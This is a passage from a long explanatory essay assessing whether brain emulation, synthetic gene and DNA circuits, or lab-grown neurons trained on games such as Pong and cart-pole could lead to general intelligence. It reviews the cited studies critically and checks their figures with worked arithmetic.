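Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network, without a wiring map, on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 visual cortex neurons while mice watched films. The network also received each mouse's pupil position and running speed, since both affect how the neurons respond. The network's core was shared across mice and learned from eight of them. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and trained only the parts that link it to that animal's eyes, behaviour and neurons. The resulting model predicted the neurons' responses to new images and films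 better than a network trained from scratch on each mouse.

Wang's model simulates brain activity, while Billeh's is also meant to reproduce its causes. If a drug weakens one type of synapse, a researcher can weaken the corresponding synapse in Billeh's model and see what changes. Wang's model has no corresponding synapse, so simulating the drug's effect would require recordings from drugged mice.

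A new Stanford initiative also plans to learn from recordings, but in people. It aims to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex makes a stricter test possible. Researchers could build a model from the wiring of some of its neurons, without using their recorded activity, and then check whether the model predicts that activity. We would learn more about the prospects for brain emulation from this test than from another human-scale simulation with random connections.

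### When might someone emulate a mouse or a human?

Forecasts vary a great deal, partly because people mean different things by a simulated brain:

| Who | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Markram | 2009 | A human brain in ten years | 2019 |
| Eon Systems | 2026 | A mouse brain in two years | 2028 |
| Allen Institute | May 2026 | A zebrafish larva and a fruit fly in three to eight years | 2029 to 2034 |
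| Allen Institute | May 2026 | A human brain in a few decades | Around 2050 or later |

Markram was wrong. By 2019 no one had mapped even a complete adult fly brain, and the human-scale simulations since then have used invented wiring.

Eon's forecast is very hard to believe if it means a model with a real mouse's wiring. Eon would have to go from 0.2 percent of a mouse brain to all of it in two years, which would cost several billion dollars at recent prices. It could meet the deadline by running 70 million neurons with statistical wiring, but that would be much closer to the Fugaku simulation than to the fly model, which uses a real connectome.

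The Allen Institute's forecasts are more plausible. They draw on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, who expect a serious attempt at a brain of under a million neurons to cost a few hundred million dollars or less. But Zanichelli and colleagues aren't a neutral source, because co-author Arkhipov works at the institute, co-author Philip Shiu holds shares in Eon, and the summary is partly an appeal for funding.

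The forecast for a human brain is the least certain, because it depends on steps that nobody has tried at scale. Mapping would have to become at least 86 times cheaper per neuron, and researchers would have to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour without recording its activity. If a mouse emulation built that way behaved like a mouse, a human emulation within a few decades would seem much more likely. Without that, better supercomputers would only let researchers run larger networks with the wrong connections.

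## Can engineered molecules and cells be made to think?

Simulating a human brain requires a wiring map that nobody has and a supercomputer to run the simulation. Synthetic biology needs neither, because living material already does what a simulation has to calculate. Evolution produced a general intelligence from cells, and engineers can now write DNA and reprogram cells, so perhaps they could build one too. As with simulation, the question here is about AGI.

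### George Church's case

In *Hybrid bio-opto-electronics for AI* (2018), the Harvard geneticist George Church argued to an audience of AI engineers that the brain is unsurpassed at many key tasks yet uses only 20 watts, that DNA stores data more compactly than electronics, and that biotechnology is getting cheaper faster than electronics is. He also said that his team had cut the time for growing many brain structures in the lab from 400 days to 4. This speedup might allow engineers to build computers that combine living tissue, light and electronics.

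An enthusiastic account of the talk, Data Science Central's *A Wetware Approach to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, quotes him as saying that researchers were "well on our way to reproducing every kind of structure in the brain". It adds that something unknown is easier to copy in living tissue than to translate into silicon, where nobody could be sure the translation was right. This applies Sandberg and Bostrom's argument for copying without understanding to living tissue.

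Nobody has yet grown a brain that thinks. Researchers can produce many specific types of neuron, but brain organoids still lack much of the anatomy and fine wiring of a developing brain. Rouleau, Murugan and Kaplan (2021), in *Toward studying cognition in a dish*, considered it unclear whether engineered neural tissue could reproduce cognition at all. In Live Science's *Lab-grown minibrains will be used as ‘biological hardware’ to create new biocomputers* (2023), the Stanford law professor Hank Greely says that a large number of neurons doesn't make a brain without the right architecture and environment, just as a million pieces of cut stone don't make Chartres Cathedral. Growing the cells in 4 days instead of 400 would not by itself provide that architecture or environment.

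Church's talk also covered MICrONS, a US government project to map a piece of mouse visual cortex and use its wiring to improve machine learning. The project produced the map, which covers the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex described earlier, but it hasn't revolutionised machine learning.

Church hoped to grow tissue whose neurons would mostly wire themselves. Other engineers have tried to design the logic directly, beginning with genes.

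### A switch made of two genes

Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, gave bacteria a one-bit memory. They used two genes, each of which makes a repressor, a protein that switches the other gene off. If *u* and *v* are the concentrations of the two repressors, in suitable units, they change as follows:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_1}{1+v^{\beta}} - u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_2}{1+u^{\gamma}} - v$$

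The first term in each equation is production, which can't exceed α and falls as the other repressor builds up. The second term is loss, which happens as the cell breaks proteins down and dilutes them by growing. The exponents β and γ measure how sharply each repressor acts, which depends partly on whether several copies have to work together.

Suppose both α's are 10, both exponents are 2, and the cell starts with *u* at 3 and *v* at 1. The cell makes the first repressor at a rate of 10/(1 + 1²) = 5 and loses it at a rate of 3, so *u* rises. It makes the second at a rate of 10/(1 + 3²) = 1 and loses it at the same rate, so *v* is steady at first. But as *u* rises, production of *v* falls, which lets *u* rise further. The cell settles with *u* at about 9.9 and *v* at about 0.1. If it starts with *u* at 1 and *v* at 3, it settles with *u* at about 0.1 and *v* at about 9.9. In theory it could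 also stay with both at 2, but any small disturbance would tip it toward one of the other two states.

Adding a chemical that disables the more abundant repressor flips the switch. If *u* is high and the chemical disables the first repressor, the cell makes the second at nearly the full rate of 10. Once *v* is high, the second repressor shuts off production of the first, and the cell stays in the new state after the chemical is gone.

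The cell can store a memory only if the repression is sharp enough. With both exponents at 1, *u* and *v* both settle at about 2.7 wherever they start, so the cell retains no information about its starting state. The two production rates also have to be reasonably balanced, or the same repressor always dominates.

Gardner and colleagues built six versions, and five worked as switches. The sixth failed, probably because its two sides weren't balanced. Cells glowed green in only one of the two states. In the version they studied most closely, both states lasted for the full 22 hours of the test, even as the cells grew and divided. Heat switched the green state off in 35 minutes or less. Switching it on took up to six hours, because the cells had to grow enough to dilute the old repressor.

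### From switches to logic gates

The same kind of repressor can make a logic gate. In a NOR gate, either of two input signals makes the cell produce a repressor that turns the output gene off, so the output is on only when both inputs are off. Engineers can build any logical operation from enough NOR gates. For example, three of them can make an AND gate, whose output is on only when inputs A and B are both on. One gate reverses A, a second reverses B, and the third takes those two results as its inputs.

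Shin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Programming Escherichia coli to function as a digital display*, used such gates to copy a chip from old calculators. The chip takes a digit in binary code and selects which of seven bars to light up. In the bacterial version, four chemicals stand for the four binary places, so the digit 3, or 0011, is entered by adding only the last two. Each bar is a separate strain of *E. coli* with a circuit that controls whether it glows. Software designed the DNA, and all seven circuits gave the right output for all 16 combinations of chemicals.

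The largest circuit had 12 repressors and 2 activators (proteins that switch genes on) in one cell. Four of these proteins would have served as sensors for the chemicals, leaving about ten for the gates, which was enough to control one bar of a calculator display.

Gates are hard to add to a cell because each one needs a repressor that doesn't interfere with the others, and each uses some of the machinery the cell needs to grow. Shin and colleagues found this out with an earlier design, in which an accidental mutation had increased the number of copies of the circuit fivefold. The gates worked better, but the cells grew poorly in some states and picked up mutations that broke the circuit, so the team had to start again.

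Evolution makes this problem worse, because when a circuit slows growth, a cell that loses it to mutation can outgrow its neighbours. The final version ran for 88 hours, or about 130 cell divisions. A mutant without the circuit that divided 10 percent faster would have divided 143 times, and its numbers relative to the other cells would have grown 2<sup>13</sup>-fold, or about 8,000-fold. Shin and colleagues avoided this by making the second design less demanding on the cell. *Precision design of stable genetic circuits* describes another approach, which puts the circuits into the bacterium's chromosome. The largest had six gates and four sensors.

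Researchers can also divide a problem among several kinds of cell. Physics World describes a set of 14 engineered bacteria that researchers in India mixed in different combinations to solve ten problems, such as whether a number is prime or a letter is a vowel. According to Scienceline (2025), each bacterium acted like a neuron in a network, and the mixture glowed green for yes and crimson for no. However, the researchers chose the mixture for each problem, and there were so few possible inputs that they could list every correct answer in advance. Determining whether 7 is prime in this way is closer to looking up the answer than calculating it.

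### Neural networks made of DNA

Other engineers compute without cells, using short strands of DNA in a test tube. Two strands stick together if their sequences match. Suppose strand X is bound to a longer strand but leaves a few letters at one end of it uncovered. A new strand, Y, which matches the whole longer strand, can bind to the uncovered letters and then push X off, one letter at a time. X is then free to push off another strand. Engineers control which strand releases which by choosing the sequences.

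In 2011, Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree used 130 DNA strands to calculate the square root of a four-bit number (*Scaling Up Digital Circuit Computation with DNA Strand Displacement Cascades*). The same year, they and Jehoshua Bruck made a network of four artificial neurons that could recall the closest of four stored patterns when given an incomplete one. They trained the network on an ordinary computer, then made molecules that implemented it.

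Qian's group at Caltech later used DNA to recognise handwritten digits. Caltech's *Test Tube Artificial Neural Network Recognizes Molecular Handwriting* describes the 2018 version. Each image was a 10-by-10 grid, with a different DNA strand for each of the 100 pixels. To present a digit, the researchers mixed in the strands for the 20 pixels it used. The network gave each possible digit *j* a score:

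$$s_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the strand for pixel *i* is in the tube and 0 if it isn't. The weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the concentration of a molecule that links pixel *i* to digit *j*, so a higher concentration makes the pixel count for more.

Suppose an image contains two pixels. The first adds 3 units of "six" strands and 1 of "seven" strands, and the second adds 2 units of "six" and none of "seven", for a total of 5 units of "six" and 1 of "seven". Another molecule, called the annihilator, then binds one strand of each kind and inactivates both. Once it has removed one unit of each, 4 units of "six" remain and no "seven". Further reactions restore the "six" signal to full strength and produce a coloured glow.

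The 2018 DNA network correctly identified all 36 sixes and sevens that the researchers tested, and a larger version could classify patterns as one of nine digits. But a conventional computer had calculated the weights, so the DNA applied a decision rule it hadn't learned. A later DNA network distinguished 32 categories, according to *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots*.

Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* reports that this changed in 2025, when Kevin Cherry and Qian made a network that forms its memories in the test tube. The links between pixels and digits start switched off. When the researchers add an example of a digit, reactions switch on the links between that digit and the pixels in the example. After several examples, the concentrations of certain strands record which pixels tend to go with which digit, and the network can use them to classify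 patterns it hasn't seen. Huang and Noh (2025), in *DNA Circuits That Learn*, point out that the whole process takes place without enzymes.

This is real learning, but simple. The network seems to keep something like a tally, whereas large software networks learn mainly by measuring their mistakes and adjusting millions or billions of weights to reduce them. A DNA network also can't easily count a pixel as evidence against a digit. *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* explains that this would need a negative weight, and concentrations can't be negative.

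Size is another problem. According to *A profile in courage*, a commentary on the work, the network needed about 1,200 different pieces of DNA. If it distinguishes between two digits, it has 200 links between pixels and digits, so each link takes about six pieces. At that rate, a network with 70 billion weights, as many as the language model behind Centaur, would need 420 billion kinds of DNA, each of which would have to avoid reacting with nearly all the others. A better design could reduce the number, but Cherry and Qian needed seven years to get this one working. Cherry compares the work to patching a leaky dam, where fixing one leak caused another elsewhere.

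DNA circuits also tend to run down, because producing an answer uses up specially prepared molecules. Caltech's *Heat-Rechargeable Design Powers Nanoscale Molecular Machines* describes circuits that heat can recharge. A system that learned over months would need a similar way to recharge.

### A protein network inside human cells

In *A synthetic protein-level neural network in mammalian cells*, Chen, Linton and colleagues (2024) built a similar competition out of proteins, which can act on a cell's own machinery. Their network compares the amounts of two input proteins inside human kidney cells grown in the lab. Each input brings together the two halves of a protein-cutting enzyme. Each completed enzyme protects more of its own parts from destruction and cuts up the other enzyme, so a small difference between their amounts tends to grow.

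The weights are again amounts of molecules. If nine-tenths of the molecules that can bind the first input belong to the first enzyme, that enzyme receives about nine-tenths of the input's effect. By changing these proportions, Chen and colleagues could adjust how large a lead the second input needed to win. They also added a third enzyme, which gave the network a third possible answer, and connected one of the outputs to a protein that kills the cell, so that cells lived or died depending on which input was larger.

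The complete two-input network uses only eight starting proteins. These can combine and cut one another into 158 proteins and complexes, which take part in 310 reactions in the researchers' simulation. The output was almost always clear-cut in simulated cells but more gradual in real ones, possibly because of random variation. Even comparing two numbers takes a lot of chemistry, and each new enzyme adds more possible unwanted reactions.

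### How much of an organism can engineers design?

A thinking organism would need far more than a few added genes, so engineering one depends partly on how much of a genome people can design. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States assembled a bacterial genome of about 1.08 million DNA letters from chemically made pieces. They put it into a cell of a related species, which grew and divided under the control of the new genome. But they had copied the sequence from a natural bacterium, apart from some small changes and a few added "watermarks".

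In 2016, the institute produced a cell with only 473 genes by removing nearly everything the cell could live without. Biologists didn't know exactly what 149 of those genes did. Work on Syn3A, a slightly larger relative that modellers now simulate, has since explained some of them, but not all. Engineers can copy a gene without knowing why a cell needs it, but they can't really design one without that knowledge.

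The international Sc2.0 project is more ambitious. It is rebuilding the genome of baker's yeast, which has 16 chromosomes and about 12 million DNA letters. Its members removed repeated sequences, moved some genes and added sites where they can later shuffle the genome. They finished the last chromosome in early 2025 but still had to combine them all in one cell. The new genome is a heavily edited version of the natural one, and cells with these chromosomes are still yeast.

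AI models have begun to write genomes. In September 2025, a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that it had used Evo, a language model trained on DNA, to design viruses that infect *E. coli*. The template was a natural virus with 11 genes and about 5,400 DNA letters. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A newer model, Evo 2, also generated sequences as long as the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, but its developers had checked these only on a computer when they presented them in 2025.

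These models could eventually make it possible to write large genomes that work. But the human genome is more than half a million times as long as that virus's, and designing and testing a brain would be even harder than writing a genome of that length. Copying a human genome would at best produce an ordinary human brain. To design a better one, engineers would have to know how changes in DNA alter the way billions of cells grow and connect. They would then have to wait for the brain to develop and learn before they could test it, whereas they can test a virus by seeing whether it infects bacteria.

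### Speed, size and wiring

Gene and protein circuits are extremely slow compared with neurons and chips:

| System | Time for one step |
|---|---|
| Computer chip | Less than a nanosecond |
| Neuron | About a millisecond per spike |
| Genetic toggle switch | Up to 35 minutes one way, up to 6 hours the other |
| Protein network in human cells | About 3 hours to a clear lead (simulated) |
| Bacterial calculator display | 8 hours allowed for each new digit |

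Under the Common Model of Cognition, a crossword clue that takes ten minutes to solve requires 12,000 cycles. If each cycle took three hours, solving the clue would take about four years.

One might hope to make up for this by using many molecules or bacteria, because they are tiny. Each bar in the display was a 20-microlitre drop that held up to 1.22 billion bacteria. About 70 such drops, which would fill less than a third of a teaspoon, would contain as many cells as the brain has neurons. A droplet of Cherry and Qian's DNA network likewise holds billions of strands, all reacting at once.

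But the bacteria in a drop all carry the same circuit, so a billion of them all perform the same computation. A chemical released into the drop drifts to every cell, so to send separate signals, engineers need a different chemical for each one and cells that respond only to that chemical. A brain can reuse the same few dozen chemicals because its neurons are physically connected, and even neighboring neurons can connect to completely different cells.

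Bacteria could send more varied messages if they exchanged DNA. *Engineering intercellular communication using M13 phagemid and CRISPR-based gene regulation* describes *E. coli* that send one another DNA packed into virus particles. DNA has a huge number of possible sequences, so in principle each message could have its own address, but it would arrive far more slowly than a neuron's spike.

### What the circuits are good for

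Most people who build these circuits aren't trying to make AGI, and slowness hardly matters for many of their purposes. A cell that detects cancer can be useful even if it takes hours to respond, and it works where nobody could put a computer. *Programming Next‐Generation Synthetic Biosensors by Genetic Circuit Design* describes immune cells that attack only if they detect three particular molecules on a cancer cell's surface. This three-input AND gate could spare healthy cells that carry only one or two of the molecules. *Breast Tumor Diagnosis Based on Molecular Learning Vector Quantization Neural Networks* describes a DNA network used to help diagnose breast tumours. Qian imagines bandages that adapt to a person's skin and coatings that repair cracks in an aeroplane.

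Ideas can also travel from biology into software. Genetic Literacy Project's *Can synthetic biology help deliver an AI brain*, by the synthetic biology promoter John Cumbers, makes the milder suggestion that better tools for studying brain circuits will inspire better AI programs. This is much easier to believe than the claim that a system built in a test tube will overtake those programs.

### What general intelligence would require

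For engineered molecules or cells to approach AGI, their circuits would need millions of times as many parts that don't interfere with one another. The circuits would also have to respond in a fraction of a second, keep working for years without mutating, and learn from their mistakes across many different tasks. None of this is known to be impossible, but progress has been slow. The toggle switch stored one bit in 2000, and twenty years later the most complex circuit in the calculator display had only about ten gates.

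Each cell would also need dedicated connections to thousands of specific other cells, and a way to strengthen or weaken each connection separately. Building all this would more or less mean reinventing the neuron. Stem cells already turn into neurons that fire in milliseconds and grow their own connections, so they would probably be a better starting point for making living material think.

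## What can living neurons grown in a dish learn?

If neurons grown in a dish are to lead to AGI, they have to learn from the results of what they do, as a child's brain does. Researchers have to give them a task, and for more than 20 years have been trying to teach them, mostly with robots and simple games.

### How a game reaches the cells

Software uses the electrodes under the cells to run a closed loop:

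1. It turns the state of the game into electrical pulses at chosen electrodes.
2. It counts the spikes at other electrodes.
3. It converts the counts into a move and updates the game.
4. It sends feedback, which is another pattern of pulses that depends on how the game went.

Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is near the top of the screen, and the software stimulates the electrode that stands for "high". If it then counts 12 spikes in the area for "up" and 7 in the area for "down", it moves the paddle up. The experimenters chose which area stands for "up", and nothing in the cells determines this. The culture can play well only if its connections change so that a pulse at "high" produces more spikes in the "up" area than in the "down" area.

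Feedback is the hard part of training neurons in a dish. Cortical neurons grown this way have no dopamine system to signal reward, so experimenters have to find pulses that happen to strengthen the useful connections. In a 2024 preprint, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues say that knowledge of how neurons learn hasn't yet produced a reliable way to do this.

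### Early robots

In 2000, researchers used part of the brain of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to control a robot. Over the next ten years, others connected cultured neurons, usually from rats, to a simulated animal, a flight simulator and several wheeled robots. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* (2025) describes how the software turned spikes into movement. For wheeled robots, it could set a wheel's speed in proportion to a neuron's firing rate. For a robotic arm, it calculated the centre of the culture's activity:

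$$c = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,p_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the position of electrode *i* and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of spikes it detects. If electrodes at 1, 2 and 3 millimetres detect 10, 20 and 30 spikes, the centre is at 140/60, or about 2.3 millimetres. The arm moves as the centre does.

A robot can move this way without the neurons learning anything, since random spikes would move it too. In 2001, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom tried to teach rat neurons a particular response. They stimulated a culture with slow pulses and stopped as soon as it responded as they wanted. *Emerging brain organoids* (2025) reports that the cultures learned to give the expected response. In 2008, Steve Potter's group went further and used patterns of pulses to train a culture towards a goal, but a pattern that worked at one time often failed at another. Robbins and colleagues call this work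 promising but say that few significant advances followed it.

### DishBrain and Pong

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. Most of the team worked at or with Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. They grew flat layers of cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells, with about a million cells per plate. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the game's ball to the cells. The choice of active electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, gave further information about its position.

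If the paddle hit the ball, every electrode gave the same pulses, 100 per second for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the cells got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation before the ball set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory associated with co-author Karl Friston. According to the theory, a living system acts to reduce surprise, the gap between what it predicts and what it senses, so neurons should change their activity to avoid the unpredictable pulses.

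The main experiment compared the first 5 minutes of play with the following 15, in 399 sessions:

| Group | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Neurons that got no information about the game | 42 | No |
| Plates with no cells | 80 | No |
| Simulated paddle moved by random noise | 38 | No |

Kagan and colleagues also found no learning in cells that aren't neurons. They reported *t* statistics of 10.44 for human neurons and 6.15 for mouse neurons. If these come from comparing the two periods within each session, the average improvements were about 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations. These are substantial changes, but from a low starting point. The human neurons began by playing worse than the empty plates, and even later they didn't have significantly more rallies of over three hits than the empty plates did. The 138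 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they provide less evidence than 138 independent sessions would.

A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual pulses, some got silence after a miss, and for others the ball bounced and play continued. Only the usual feedback made rallies longer over a session. This is good evidence that feedback matters, but the results don't fully fit the theory. The team used the variety of the neurons' responses as a rough measure of surprise, and silence raised that measure even more than the unpredictable pulses did, so a simple version of the theory would predict that silence trains neurons at least as well. The cultures also didn't improve from one day to the next over three days of testing.

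In 2024, another team reported that a gel that responds to electricity but contains no cells also improved at Pong. Robbins and colleagues cite this result as a reason for careful controls, because a material may be able to improve at a game simply because its past affects how it conducts electricity.

### An organoid that helps to recognise voices

In 2023, Feng Guo's group at Indiana University described Brainoware, a system that uses a human brain organoid to identify speakers. The group used 240 clips of eight men speaking Japanese vowels. Software turned each clip into a pattern of pulses, the organoid responded with spikes, and a second program predicted from the spikes who was speaking.

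This is reservoir computing, the method Brunton and colleagues compared with their worm-controlled fly, so the organoid doesn't have to learn anything. According to Guo, Brainoware used conventional hardware for its input and output layers, and the output layer was the part trained to interpret the organoid.

According to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* (2026), the system's accuracy in identifying eight speakers rose from about 51 percent to 78 percent with training, and the organoid's connections changed. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The software could already identify the speaker about half the time before that training, and the organoid's changes may account for some of the 27-point gain. Measuring the tissue's contribution would also require training the same simple program on the original pulses, without an organoid in between.

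Brainoware could also predict the next values of the Hénon map, a short formula that produces a chaotic series of numbers. It was slightly less accurate than a standard kind of artificial neural network, according to Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths*.

### The CL1 and Doom

In March 2025, Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a box that contains human neurons on an electrode chip and the equipment to keep them alive. It cost about $35,000, and the company said the cells could live for up to six months. Customers can also rent access and program the neurons over the internet, so they don't need a biology lab.

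In early 2026, an independent developer used Cortical Labs' system to make neurons play the shooter Doom. The neurons reportedly did better than random firing but far worse than good human players. Doom is much harder than Pong because the player has to explore a building, find enemies and aim at them. But a few dozen electrodes can't carry the whole screen image, so software has to reduce it to something like "enemy on the left" for the neurons, and then convert their spikes into moves.

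If training adjusts that software, the software itself might learn much of the game, as may have happened with the virtual flies that play Beat Saber. Researchers can check for this by replacing the living neurons' spikes with random ones, retraining the software and seeing how much worse it plays.

### Balancing a pole

In the most careful test so far, Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, grew organoids from mouse stem cells and connected them to a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. The cart has to keep moving to stop the pole from falling, much as a person moves their hand to balance a ruler on it. The team published the work in Cell Reports in 2026, and the details are in the 2024 preprint.

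They first mapped each organoid by stimulating up to 32 neurons 50 times each and recording which others fired within about 10 milliseconds. From this map they chose two input neurons, two output neurons and a separate set of training neurons. When the pole was upright, both inputs received about 1.1 pulses per second. As it neared the point of falling, at 16 degrees, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. The software subtracted one output neuron's firing rate from the other's and used the difference to push the cart left or right with a force of up to 10 newtons.

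The organoid received no training signal while the pole was up. After each fall, the software compared the average time of the last 5 attempts with that of the last 20. If the recent average was lower, such as 10 seconds against 12, the software stimulated some of the training neurons for 300 milliseconds. If the recent average was higher, it did nothing.

In the adaptive version, the software also learned which pair of neurons to stimulate. It kept a value *V* for each choice and updated it after each attempt:

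$$V_{\text{new}} = V + 0.3\,(R - V)\,E$$

Here *R* is how long the pole stayed up, and *E* records how recently the software used that pair. *E* is 1 the first time the software uses the pair and shrinks to 0.3 of its previous value after each attempt without it. Suppose a pair has a value of 12 and an *E* of 1. If the next attempt lasts 22 seconds, the pair's value rises to 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 15. If the following attempt lasts 20 seconds and the software hasn't used the pair again, the value rises only to 15 + 0.3 × 5 × 0.3 = 15.45.

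The software then picks each choice with a probability proportional to its value. Ten training neurons can form 45 pairs. If the other 44 pairs each have a value of 10, raising this pair's value from 12 to 15 increases its chance of selection from 2.7 to 3.3 percent. The software therefore keeps trying many pairs and only slowly comes to favour the good ones.

### What the training achieved

Each training cycle usually lasted 15 minutes, followed by 45 minutes of rest. The researchers called a cycle proficient if the best tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a time that the best of several random controllers exceeded only 1 percent of the time. In the preprint, the percentages correspond to these numbers of cycles:

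| Training | Proficient cycles | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 131 | 2.3% |
| Random sets of five neurons | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 21 of 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 64 of 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* reports the published paper's main result as a rise from 4.5 to 46 percent. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* reports 2.3 percent for organoids with no feedback. The data released with the paper, in Robbins's *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (2025), cover 19 organoids and 432 cycles, as many cycles as in the table.

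The headline comparison exaggerates the effect of choosing the neurons well. The 46 percent comes from experiments that used adaptive training in every cycle, while random training alternated with other conditions. The fairer comparison is between 22.8 and 4.4 percent, still a fivefold difference. But random training used five neurons at a time and adaptive training used two, so random pairs would be a better control, because pairs might work better however they are chosen.

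After the 45-minute rest, performance fell back to where it had started. This makes it puzzling that adaptive training worked twice as well when the researchers used it in every cycle. The preprint shows the values of different pairs changing over a whole experiment, so the software may have become better at choosing which neurons to stimulate after several cycles, even though the tissue had to learn again. This could explain the difference, but the organoids used in the longer experiments might also have been better.

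The tissue did change within a cycle. In a successful organoid, the output neurons' firing had no clear relation to the pole's angle in early attempts, but in later attempts it pushed the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who wasn't involved in the study, said the results show that the ability to adapt is built into cortical tissue, even without dopamine or a body. That seems right for short-term changes, but David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks long-term learning will probably need organoids with several brain regions.

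### What software needs to balance the same pole

A program can balance the pole with one line of arithmetic. Let θ be the angle in degrees and ω the speed at which the pole is falling, in degrees per second. The force, in newtons, could be

$$F = \theta + 0.3\,\omega$$

If the pole leans 4 degrees to the right and is falling at 10 degrees per second, the program pushes the cart right with 7 newtons. In the usual version of the task, with a one-kilogram cart and a light pole a metre long, this rule always brings a slightly tilted pole back upright, so the program can balance the pole for as long as the simulation runs without learning anything.

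A fairer comparison would be with software that also learns the task. In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built a program that used two simple neuron-like elements to learn to balance a pole. An organoid can contain several million real neurons, though the Santa Cruz team used only a few of them directly. Robbins and colleagues chose the task because it is a standard benchmark and easy to simulate, and they weren't trying to beat software.

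### The organoid intelligence programme

Other researchers do hope to use organoids as computers. Thomas Hartung's team at Johns Hopkins University coined the term "organoid intelligence" for this work, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* (2025). *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*, the report of a 2022 meeting, says the aim is to use organoids for "biocomputing and synthetic intelligence". Researchers in the programme also hope to learn how memory works and how diseases damage it. To do this, they want to grow larger and longer-lived organoids, add cells and genes involved in learning, and connect the organoids to better electrodes and machine learning.

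In Hollender's *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells* (2023), the programme's founders promise unprecedented advances in speed, processing power, storage and data efficiency, while using less energy. The gain in speed is the least likely, since neurons are much slower than chips. The claims about data efficiency and energy use are more plausible.

### Do living neurons learn from less experience?

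People learn many things from far fewer examples than software does, so perhaps neurons in a dish do too. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares DishBrain with deep reinforcement learning programs and reports that the cultures did better than the programs at Pong when both had the same amount of practice.

The result may well be true, but these programs are known for needing a lot of practice. They start with random settings and are designed to reach a high level after thousands of games, while the cultures stop improving at a low level after a few minutes. Some other programs learn very quickly. In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen's PILCO learned to swing up and balance a real pole after less than 20 seconds of practice. The Santa Cruz organoids had 15 minutes per cycle to learn an easier version, in which the pole started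 almost upright.

The cultures also get help that doesn't count as practice. Researchers decide what the signals at each electrode represent, and the Santa Cruz team tried different input and output neurons if an organoid never kept the pole up for 10 seconds in its first cycle. If the tissue forgets within 45 minutes, it has to repeat the practice next time, while a program can save what it has learned.

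### Do they save energy?

*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) says that even energy-saving chips modelled on neurons would need kilowatts to megawatts to reach the complexity of the cortex, compared with the brain's 20 watts. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out access to organoids, has gone further, saying that living processors could use a million times less power than digital ones.

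Dividing the brain's 20 watts by its 86 billion neurons gives about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron, or 0.23 milliwatts for a culture of a million. A large graphics processor uses several hundred watts, over a million times as much as the culture, but it also does vastly more work. The rule above needs perhaps 20 operations a second to balance the pole. Even at a billionth of a joule per operation, which is high for a modern chip, the arithmetic uses 20 billionths of a watt, about as much as 90 neurons. The million-neuron culture uses about 10,000 times as much.

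The rest of the equipment uses much more power than the tissue. The cells need an incubator at body temperature, pumps or people to change their fluid, amplifiers to detect their spikes and an ordinary computer to run the game. If all this takes 100 watts, the tissue accounts for about one part in 400,000 of the total, and nearly all of the supposed energy saving disappears. A small microcontroller could balance the pole on a few milliwatts in total.

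The power overhead of keeping neurons alive would matter less with more tissue. A resting person uses about 100 watts, only about five times the 20 watts the brain uses. If engineers could keep a brain-sized mass of neurons alive that efficiently, and it could do useful work, it might save power. They can't currently grow anything close to that size.

### Why organoids stay small

Organoids are smaller than a peppercorn, mainly because they have no blood supply. Oxygen has to seep in from the surrounding fluid, and cells too far from the surface die. Suppose it reaches cells up to 0.3 millimetres deep. In a ball of tissue 3 millimetres across, about half the volume gets oxygen:

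$$1 - \left(\frac{1.2}{1.5}\right)^3 \approx 0.49$$

In a ball of neural tissue 3 centimetres across with no blood vessels, only about 6 percent of the cells would be close enough to the surface to get the oxygen they need. In 2025, Annie Kathuria's group at Johns Hopkins joined organoids representing different brain regions and included tissue that formed rudimentary blood vessels. The vessels are a step forward, but they can keep a large organoid alive only if something pumps blood or a substitute through them.

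### Immature cells and missing connections

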